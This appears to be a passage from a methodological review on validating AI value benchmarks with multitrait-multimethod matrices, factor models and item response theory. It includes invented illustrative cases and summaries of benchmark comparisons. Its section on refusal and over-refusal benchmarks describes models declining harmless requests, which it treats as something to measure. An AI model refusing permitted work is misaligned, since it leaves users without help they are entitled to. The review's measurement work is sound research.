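Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same value should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, which is the evidence of convergent validity. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity:

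- Two measures of care should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure that shares neither its value nor its method.
- They should also correlate more strongly with each other than care does with another value measured by the same method.
- The values should be related in the same way whatever the method. If care is closer to fairness than to authority in the questionnaire, the same should be true in the vignettes and the advice.

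Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the comparison with measures that share neither value nor method. They thought failing the comparison within a single method was probably typical of research on individual differences.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for checking the pattern of relationships between traits. It takes the correlations between traits under one method and correlates them with the same set under another method. The index would be close to meaningless here because three values give only three correlations per method, whereas ten values would give 45.

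### Choices that decide what the matrix can show

Existing benchmarks rarely allow this analysis. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that nobody has systematically varied the methods these benchmarks use, and that the concepts behind them are often vague. Developers of a new value benchmark can plan for the analysis, but they have to avoid several mistakes.

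The authority vignette above sets authority against saving time, which is not one of the three values being measured. If every vignette instead set two of the three values against each other, each choice for care would also be a choice against fairness or authority, and the three scores would add up to a constant. If the scores also had equal variances, their correlations with one another would average −0.50, whatever the models valued.

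All three methods should also use the same list of situations. If the Likert items are about bosses and the vignettes are about parents, a low correlation could come from the difference in method or from models treating bosses and parents differently.

Campbell and Fiske recommend using methods that are as independent as possible, with different sources of data and different scoring procedures. Likert items and vignettes both offer fixed options, so they are less independent of each other than either is of free text. Having a language model code the free text could make it less independent of the other two methods, since Contreras found that self-reported responsiveness agreed much better with models' ratings than with people's.

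Some overlap between methods is tolerable because it raises all the correlations between those methods, including the ones between different values. Researchers can still check whether the correlations for the same value are higher.

### Three invented cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. Every score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80, and is a sum of four parts:

score = value + method + general ability + error

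General ability is whatever raises a model's scores on everything, such as skill at recognizing the approved answer. The variances of the value, method and ability parts are v, m and g. The total variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.20, so v + m + g = 0.80. The parts are independent, except that each pair of the three values correlates at 0.25.

Because each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals the variance they share. Two measures of the same value share all of v, while measures of different values share only a quarter of it. Two scores share m only if they come from the same method, and all nine scores share g. Therefore:

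same value, different method = v + g

different value, same method = 0.25v + m + g

different value, different method = 0.25v + g

| Invented case | v | m | g | Same value, different method | Different value, same method | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-driven | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Method-driven | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Ability-driven | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

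The 0.69 in the ability-driven case, for example, is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.6875.

The value-driven benchmark meets all the criteria. The method-driven one is easy to identify because a model's care score on the questionnaire barely predicts its care score on the vignettes. All three benchmarks are equally reliable, so a reliability study would not distinguish them.

The ability-driven benchmark would mislead researchers who measured only care. Using Likert items and vignettes, they would find a correlation of 0.60 between the two methods, exactly as in the value-driven case, and would report convergent validity. But the value contributes only 0.15 of that correlation, and ability contributes the other 0.45. Researchers would see the problem if they also measured fairness and authority. Care scores correlate with scores for other values at 0.49 when the methods differ and at 0.69 when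 the method is the same. The first figure is only slightly below 0.60 and the second is above it, so the benchmark fails to discriminate between values.

Ability raises all three correlations by the same amount, so subtracting one from another removes it:

(same value, different method) − (both different) = v × (1 − 0.25)

This gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 for the value-driven case and 0.1125/0.75 = 0.15 for the other two. Subtracting "both different" from "different value, same method" similarly recovers m.

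*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Serapio-García and colleagues had models play characters, uses a rule based on a similar subtraction. It compares two personality questionnaires and accepts a trait as distinct if its correlation with the same trait on the other questionnaire exceeds its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. The value-driven case passes this rule with a gap of 0.45, and the other two cases fail with gaps of 0.11. However, a fixed threshold is risky for moral values, which may be closely related without being identical. If two values correlated at 0.60, even scores that reflected only the right value and 20% error would produce a gap of 0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.32, which is below the threshold.

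The ability-driven pattern has appeared in real data. Campbell and Fiske rearranged 1936 results from a test of social intelligence and a test of mental alertness, both of which had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, with an average of 0.28. Their average correlation with mental alertness subtests of a different type was higher, at 0.33. The scores therefore did not show that the social intelligence test measured something separate from general intelligence, as its name implied.

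### Estimating the shares from real data

The subtraction only works because the correlation between the values is known to be 0.25 and every score has the same mixture of parts. With real data, researchers usually turn to confirmatory factor analysis. The standard model treats each score as

score = λ × value + μ × method + error

where λ and μ, the loadings, measure how strongly the score depends on its value and its method. If the scores and factors all have a variance of 1, the squared loadings are the variance shares. A computer searches for the loadings, error variances and correlations between factors that come closest to reproducing the observed matrix.

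For the nine-score design, the factor model has 33 unknowns to estimate from 45 observed variances and covariances: 9 value loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between values and 3 between methods. That seems to be enough information, but in practice the estimation often fails to converge or gives an impossible result, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

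Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried the standard model on 255 matrices built from a survey of American boys and 180 built from simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. It did worst on small matrices with small samples, and even the smallest samples had 125 respondents. *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* reports problems with 17 of 18 published matrices. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues, the standard model can fail even on data simulated to fit it.

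Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, explains that the standard model has no unique solution when all the loadings on each factor are equal, or when two factors cannot be told apart. Real data never meet these conditions exactly but often come close. The invented cases have equal loadings, so they show what goes wrong. Here are three explanations of the ability-driven matrix:

| Explanation | Value share | Method share | Ability share | Correlation between values | Correlation between methods |
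|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overlapping values | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Overlapping methods | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

All three produce exactly the same correlations of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.49, so the matrix alone cannot distinguish them. But they lead to very different conclusions. If the values overlap, the benchmark measures something moral quite well, but models that give more weight to harm also nearly always give more weight to fairness and authority. The scores mostly reflect answering habits that carry over between formats if it is the methods that overlap.

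A popular alternative, the correlated uniqueness model, replaces method factors with correlated errors among scores from the same method. Marsh and Bailey obtained proper solutions with it for 99% of the survey matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods have nothing in common, and it has no factor for general ability. Applied to the ability-driven case, it would return the "overlapping values" explanation and attribute 60% of the variance to the values when the true share is 15%, so getting a proper solution is a poor reason to trust the estimates.

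Good fit is not enough either, because a model can fit well and still produce implausible estimates. Kenny analyzes ratings of managers by their supervisors, their subordinates and themselves. The standard model fits these data well (p = 0.69, where a low value would indicate misfit), but one of its trait loadings is negative, which implies that a manager's rating falls as the skill being rated rises.

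To separate the three explanations, the developers could measure general ability with an unrelated test, such as mathematics, and remove its effect from all nine scores. If ability explains the matrix and the test measures it perfectly, the correlation between two measures of the same value will fall from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.27. If the values overlap and ability has nothing to do with them, the correlation will stay at 0.60. The developers could also remove the effect of model size, because Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor in analyses of capability benchmarks is often a stand-in for size.

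Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component, the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variance. This needs no extra test, but it can remove too much. In the value-driven case, the first principal component accounts for 39% of the variance even though there is no general ability, because the scores share values and methods.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues use several items for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons statistically. They do not divide the variance. The reasoning is easy to follow, and the approach suits a value benchmark well in principle, but their demonstration used data from 18,047 respondents.

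### How many models are enough?

With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.80, and one of 0.49 has an interval of about 0.12 to 0.74. A study of this size therefore could not show whether the two correlations in the ability-driven case really differ. Even in the value-driven case, the intervals for 0.60 and 0.35 overlap heavily. Averaging the nine correlations of each kind reduces the uncertainty, but less than it would if they came from nine separate groups of models. Narrowing the interval around 0.60 to between 0.49 and 0.69 takes about 160 independent models.

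Contreras could not rule out that a single factor explained models' self-reported responsiveness, human ratings of it and other models' ratings of it. If one did, self-reports and human ratings should have correlated at 0.32 or more. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with only 25 models, the shortfall could have been due to chance.

Models are also rarely independent. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that counting them separately makes results look too precise and tilts them toward the dominant families. If all models in a family answered identically, 25 models from five families would amount to five observations, and the interval around 0.60 would run from −0.60 to 0.97. Real families fall between this extreme and full independence.

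Researchers can estimate uncertainty more realistically by resampling whole families of models instead of single models, as Desai and colleagues do with 53 models from 31 families. They can also leave out one family at a time to see whether a benchmark's apparent structure depends on a single developer. When Contreras did this, most of the questionnaire's factors hardly changed. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original was only 0.61, well below the 0.95 needed to count as the same factor.

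### Models that answer alike

Correlations depend on differences between respondents. If safety training has taught every model to give nearly the same answers about harm, even a good measure of care will correlate weakly with other measures of care. Suppose we give the value-driven benchmark to a group of models whose values have only a third as much variance, with the method and error variances unchanged. Each score's total variance is then 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60. Measures of the same value now correlate at 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, and different values measured by the same method correlate at 0.25/0.60, or 0.42. The benchmark now fails the criterion that the first correlation should be higher than the second, even though its items are as good as before.

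Campbell and Fiske consider a narrow range a greater hazard when it affects some traits more than others. If models agree about harm but disagree about obedience, the matrix will make care look badly measured and authority look well measured, even if the items for both are equally good. Researchers should therefore report how much the models vary on each score. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one.

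Personas would supply more variation, but they can make a bad benchmark look good. Suppose that, in the method-driven case, personas add 2.0 to the variance of each value and change nothing else. Each score now has a variance of 3.0, of which 2.15 comes from the value. The three correlations become 0.72, 0.40 and 0.18, which are better than in the value-driven case. Yet the benchmark is no better at measuring differences between models without personas.

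### What if the construct is a composite?

Low correlations don't always mean bad measurement. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate.

Psychometricians distinguish two ways a construct can relate to its indicators. *Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, explains that a reflective construct produces the answers, while a formative construct is a weighted sum of them. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) adds that the items of a reflective scale are a sample and should correlate, whereas those of a formative scale have to cover the whole domain and need not be related. Removing one of six interchangeable care items from a reflective scale therefore makes the score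 a little noisier, while removing heart rate from the Apgar score, which is formative, changes what the score means.

Moral competence may well be a composite of separate skills, since being good at noticing the relevant facts need not predict being good at weighing them. If so, the objection is right that Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis of the items are the wrong tools.

Two methods of measuring the same moral composite should rank models similarly, even if its parts are unrelated, provided that both methods cover the same parts and give them the same weights. In the same way, two midwives who examine the same babies should arrive at similar Apgar totals, however unrelated the five signs are. The need to match parts and weights is another reason to build all the methods from one list of situations. Developers can also enter each part of a composite into the matrix as a separate construct.

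Developers who use a composite score must also justify how they combine its parts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines a composite of two benchmarks that reward refusing requests and one on excessive refusal. When the scores were simply added without aligning their directions, the average correlation between the parts was −0.18, so a gain on one part tended to come with a loss on another. The total would not be interpretable even if it were labeled "safety". Developers should also declare a construct to be a composite before they see the correlations, because otherwise they can use that label to explain away any failure of the measures to converge.

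### What if human theories of value don't describe models?

Care, fairness and authority come from a theory about people, and models may not differ from one another on those dimensions. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent question about personality. They gave 244 models from 49 families a questionnaire on the "Big Five" human personality traits to find out whether it describes models, captures the differences between them and reflects the same internal factors as in people.

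An MTMM design can do the same for values, because it doesn't assume that the constructs exist in models. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For authority, the last explanation would mean that the respect a model shows for authority in a questionnaire and the respect it shows in advice have no common cause. Repeated disagreement among several well-made methods would support the objection.

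The objection is harder to answer for constructs that nobody has included. Models may differ mainly in something with no close human counterpart, such as how strongly they prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's wishes. A matrix of human values would not reveal this, but researchers can add such a construct as another row. Contreras's factors, which came from chatbots' own behavior, are an example of a construct they could add. None of the factors' correlations with the Big Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence that the factors are distinct from the Big Five, because the largest correlation was 0.53 and there were just 25 models.

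Good results would also not show that the whole human theory applies to models. Models could differ consistently in their care scores because of their training data and developers' choices, and not because of anything that causes the same differences in people.

### What a perfect matrix leaves open

Even with enough independent models, a matrix that met every criterion could show only that care differs from the other values in the study. Campbell and Fiske note that nobody can establish that a trait is distinct from all other traits. If the developers never measured politeness, for example, their care scores might reflect politeness instead. The most useful traits to add are therefore the ones most likely to be mistaken for care.

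The three methods in this design, like Huang's, all collect statements. To find out whether the scores also reflect what models do, researchers would have to add observed behavior as a fourth method.

Correlations also don't depend on the level of the scores. Adding a point to every model's Likert score for care would leave the matrix unchanged. Researchers could conclude from a good matrix that one model gives more weight to care than another, but not that either gives it enough.

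Finally, the matrix does not show whether the values are good. A model that consistently puts obedience above preventing serious harm contributes as much to a benchmark's convergent validity as a model with the opposite priorities. Reversing all nine scores of every model would make the most caring model the least caring, but it would leave all 36 correlations unchanged.

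## What has been found when benchmarks are compared with one another?

Several benchmarks are often meant to measure the same thing, so researchers can check whether they rank models the same way. Existing benchmarks do not form a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix, though, because nobody designed them as a set. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a comparison of 56 benchmarks, using answers from 53 models. Seventeen are meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning, and 39 are meant to measure aspects of safety, such as privacy, bias or ethics.

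Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by what each one's developers say it measures. They reused the categories of HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford, where these existed, and otherwise gave similar descriptions a common label. For example, "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety" both became "safety detection". This produced four capability labels and seven safety labels.

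They dropped the four benchmarks that barely separated the models, and four others whose scores depended mainly on following the output format. One of these, bAbI, told models to answer with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 items had two-word answers such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 of those items wrong. The main analyses use the remaining 48 benchmarks.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

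Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. On average, it was 0.29 higher between capability benchmarks with the same label than between safety benchmarks with the same label. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

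However, the capability benchmarks correlated even when they were meant to measure different abilities. With summarization excluded, two benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as two with the same label. Ranking models by "knowledge" therefore gives much the same order as ranking them by "reasoning", so the labels add little information.

The pattern persists in newer models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.38 among models released from October 2024 onward, compared with 0.21 among earlier ones. A label such as "bias" may cover several different properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

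### One trait or two?

Rankings use only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks whose items have two possible outcomes. They used item response theory, which gives each model m a trait level θ and each item i a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_m − b_i)))

Under the formula, a model whose trait level is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. The researchers fitted the formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, first with a single trait level per model and then with two, one per benchmark. They held back 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted them better.

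Their measure of prediction was the AUC, or area under the curve. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the formula had given the correct one the higher chance of being correct, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result for each pair is

ΔAUC = AUC with two traits − AUC with one trait

A ΔAUC of 0.012 means that using two traits puts about 12 more of every 1,000 such pairs of answers in the right order. These were the averages:

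| Benchmarks paired | ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Capability with capability | 0.012 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |
| Safety with safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

One shared trait therefore described a model's answers to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as its answers to two capability benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of these benchmarks may really measure capability.

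The difference in rankings was small, though. Averaged over those four labels and ignoring sign, correlations with capability benchmarks were only 0.04 stronger than correlations with benchmarks of other safety concepts.

ΔAUC can also be low because the traits hardly affect the models' answers. If all 53 models got the same items right, the item difficulties alone would predict every answer. Both versions of the formula would then have an AUC of 1, and ΔAUC would be zero, whatever the two benchmarks measured. The narrow interval for ethics and capability (0.012 to 0.014) doesn't rule out this explanation. It also doesn't show how much the result would change with other models, because it comes from resampling items.

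### The two ethics benchmarks

Only two of the 48 benchmarks have the label "ethics":

| Benchmark | What its developers set out to assess | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Basic knowledge of ethics and common human values | Accuracy, averaged over its categories |
| MoralChoice, ambiguous dilemmas | Moral beliefs encoded in language models | Average likelihood of choosing an action |

The comparison of ethics benchmarks "among themselves" is therefore based on a single correlation. Desai and colleagues show it as one cell in a chart of the whole matrix and don't give the number in the text. A correlation from 53 models is imprecise. A correlation of 0.30, for example, would have a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.53 if the models were independent, but these come from only 31 families.

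ETHICS and MoralChoice also measure different constructs. ETHICS has an answer key, so its score measures agreement with human verdicts. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that MoralChoice has 687 clear-cut dilemmas, on which annotators mostly agreed, and 680 ambiguous ones without a preferred answer. Desai and colleagues dropped the clear-cut half because it barely separated the models. The ambiguous half measures which way a model leans, not how well it does. Knowing which acts most people condemn doesn't settle which side to take when people are divided, so the two benchmarks could both be valid and still not correlate.

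It is less surprising that ETHICS tracks capability, since its stated purpose is to assess knowledge and some of its items require only physical common sense. A high ETHICS score should not be taken as evidence of good moral judgment beyond general ability. The data provide much weaker evidence about moral tests as a whole. They don't cover every moral test in the collection, because GenMO, which compares models' moral judgments of male and female characters, is labelled "bias".

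Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability before comparing the benchmarks. Suppose two ethics benchmarks each correlate at 0.70 with general ability. Ability alone would then make them correlate with each other at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the correlation that remains after removing ability is

(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.22

Both benchmarks would correlate more strongly with ability than with each other, but they would still share some variance that ability doesn't explain. That variance might reflect moral judgment, or it might come from a common format. The published comparison can't establish whether the real ethics benchmarks share any such variance.

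### Shared concept or shared format?

The bias benchmarks come closest to a crossed design, because several have separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores about the same group from different benchmarks.

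They also ran a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that had to match a key, and free responses graded by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept, both statistically significant. When the regression distinguished only between judge models and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero (−0.058).

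The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because concept and format overlap heavily in this group. Judge models score all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the regression mostly compares refusal with capability. Format could appear to matter more than concept even if the scoring had no effect, because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models alike and refusal benchmarks rank them differently. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, a collection of safety tests. Its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks. This suggests an effect of format, but it is only one case, and the bias scores are better evidence.

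Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. One item in BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, describes Maria and John often going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the developers' published results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

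They did not run the same test on ETHICS, where it would also be useful. For now, the only possible comparison would be between ETHICS's correlations with capability benchmarks and its one correlation with MoralChoice.

### A pair that did separate

Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests. Developers later created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that also decline harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. The two kinds had a ΔAUC of 0.062, and no other pair of labels had a higher one. Several benchmarks contain both kinds of request and use the same judge for both, so a difference in format can't explain the separation.

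In the one-trait formula, a higher trait level always raises the chance of success, so the formula can't describe a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior for this reason, but they describe no such reversal for refusal. Some of the 0.062 could therefore reflect one trait, general caution, that counts as success on one benchmark and failure on the other. Caution is unlikely to explain all of it, because models can also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

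Even so, the pair is a good template for tests of moral values. A loyalty test that includes only cases where loyalty is admirable can't distinguish a loyal model from one that approves of everything. Adding cases where loyalty means covering up a crime would help tell the two apart.

### Moral questionnaires against moral vignettes

Comparisons of moral instruments have been much smaller. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each vignette describes a violation of one foundation, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and the respondent rates how wrong it is. Compared with people, both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument. But while people's answers to the two instruments tend to agree, the values the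 models endorsed in the questionnaire conflicted with their ratings of the vignettes, which Nunes and colleagues call hypocrisy.

This disagreement is notable because both instruments use numbered rating scales, and a shared method usually makes scores more alike. But the models are now old, and Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave no valid results, leaving only two models. That is too few to test whether a model that scores higher on loyalty than other models on one instrument also does so on the other. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, summarize the finding as a lack of correlation. A correlation across two models can only be 1 or −1, so they must be referring to differences within each model's answers.

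Later studies have used more models but only the vignettes. Kirgis tested 21 models from six developers in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Care correlated strongly with authority and purity, which the theory doesn't predict, in addition to the correlations among loyalty, authority and purity described earlier. Kirgis suggests this may be because every developer trains its models to avoid toxic output. Another possibility is that some models rate everything more harshly, which would make all the foundations correlate.

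Kirgis also found that each developer's larger and more capable models were generally further from the average American, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. This link to capability differs from the one in ETHICS because the vignettes have no answer key. It still complicates comparisons between instruments in the same way, since two value tests could correlate only because both track capability.

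Oliver and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability by giving six models the same 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between vignettes, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Gemini's figure was 0.60 for purity but only 0.05 for loyalty.

Gemini's average loyalty rating may be more reliable than its near-zero coefficient suggests, because the coefficient is also close to zero when a model considers all the disloyal acts about equally minor. To compare models by their loyalty scores, researchers need a coefficient calculated across models.

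### What value tests report about their own repeatability

Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 instruments for measuring the values or cultural orientation of language models. Only three came with statistics on repeatability: a set of stability measures, a coefficient of variation, and a criterion that compares noise with signal. Several of the others relied on the assumption that their scores would be stable. Without a reliability estimate, a weak correlation between two instruments is hard to interpret.

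The instruments also rest on different theories. Some use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. Others use Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture or the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two axes. Didenko and colleagues argue that scores can't be converted from one theory to another. Researchers could still correlate them, but they would first need to predict which scores should be related.

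GYROval asks models to choose between two legitimate courses of action. Its developers tested 20 models in different roles and on different topics, and also tested 11 of them in Russian translation and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. This is useful evidence that the test is reliable for comparing models, but not for reporting any one model's position.

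The researchers measure the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For two rankings without ties, such as one in English and one in Russian, W = (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation. Unrelated rankings would therefore score 0.5 on average rather than 0, and a W of 0.8 means a correlation of only 0.6.

Didenko and colleagues chose a single answer format partly because other work had found that different formats give different results. This makes the scores easier to interpret as answers to one kind of question, but it also means the study can't separate a model's cultural values from its way of answering forced choices.

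### Can construct validity be quantified?

In February 2026, Kearns published a method for estimating what a collection of benchmarks measures. Factor models ignore language models' size, so the main "capability" they identify tends to reflect size. Models based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between size and performance, ignore measurement error. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error.

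Kearns tested it on benchmark scores from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard. It fitted the data better than a factor model did, after accounting for complexity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did.

The method has only been fitted to capability scores, but its basic structure could be applied to values. Kirgis's results suggest that size or capability affects value scores too, so estimating that effect separately would help. The scaling part would need to change, because there is no reason to expect loyalty to rise or fall smoothly with size. The method would also have to include developers' training choices as another cause of the scores, since Kirgis found that models from the same developer often resembled one another.

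The data would be a bigger obstacle. According to Desai and colleagues, the OpenLLM Leaderboard covers 4,576 models, whereas the value studies described here cover a few dozen at most. Many developers also keep their models' sizes secret. If every value score came from a rating scale, a tendency to rate harshly could still look like a moral value, even after the method had completely removed the effect of size.

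### Has anyone published a fully crossed study?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure several moral values by several methods in many models and report the full matrix of correlations. A few studies come close to this design or use the same name.

Contreras reports a multitrait-multimethod matrix for 25 models, but it compares two kinds of self-report, chatbot traits and a Big Five personality questionnaire, and neither measures moral values. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* counts a correlation of at least 0.60 between its two Big Five questionnaires as good convergence, but agreement between such similar methods is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

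*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a grid for evaluating language models with four methods, which are asking a question directly, paraphrasing it, asking it in another language and using a persona. Such a grid could reveal prompt sensitivity, but all four methods are ways of prompting a model, and none compares its answers with its behavior.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a crossed study of values. It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including MoralChoice. For each situation, a model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer. The study scored 35 configurations of open-weight models on Schwartz's ten values and measured the same values with a separate 40-item questionnaire.

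Using the same situations for all three methods removes a common reason for disagreement. In the typical configuration with usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The link between ratings and choices passed all the researchers' checks in 10 of 17 configurations. The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it.

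Chetvergov and colleagues also compared the order in which each method ranked the ten values for the same model. These are the median rank correlations:

| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The correlations in the table are across values within one model, whereas a multitrait-multimethod matrix needs correlations across models for each value. If every model put benevolence first and power last under every method, all the correlations in the table would be high, but none of the methods would distinguish one model's values from another's. Ratings and choices are also more likely to agree with each other than with free answers, because both concern the same prewritten responses.

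Scoring problems may partly explain the weaker agreement with free answers. The main scorer found no values in 47% of the free answers, and other scorers often assigned different values. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about which values were present (kappa = 0.42). When the researchers later asked the models to choose between their own free answers and the prewritten responses, the models strongly preferred their own. The free answers therefore reflect some stable preference, but it may be for the models' own writing style rather than for particular values. Because too few answers could be scored, Chetvergov and colleagues don't claim that any model showed the same value profile across methods.

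They could still produce the missing matrix by correlating the scores across models. But only 17 configurations have complete data, and several of those are from the same families, so the correlations would be too imprecise to distinguish ten values.
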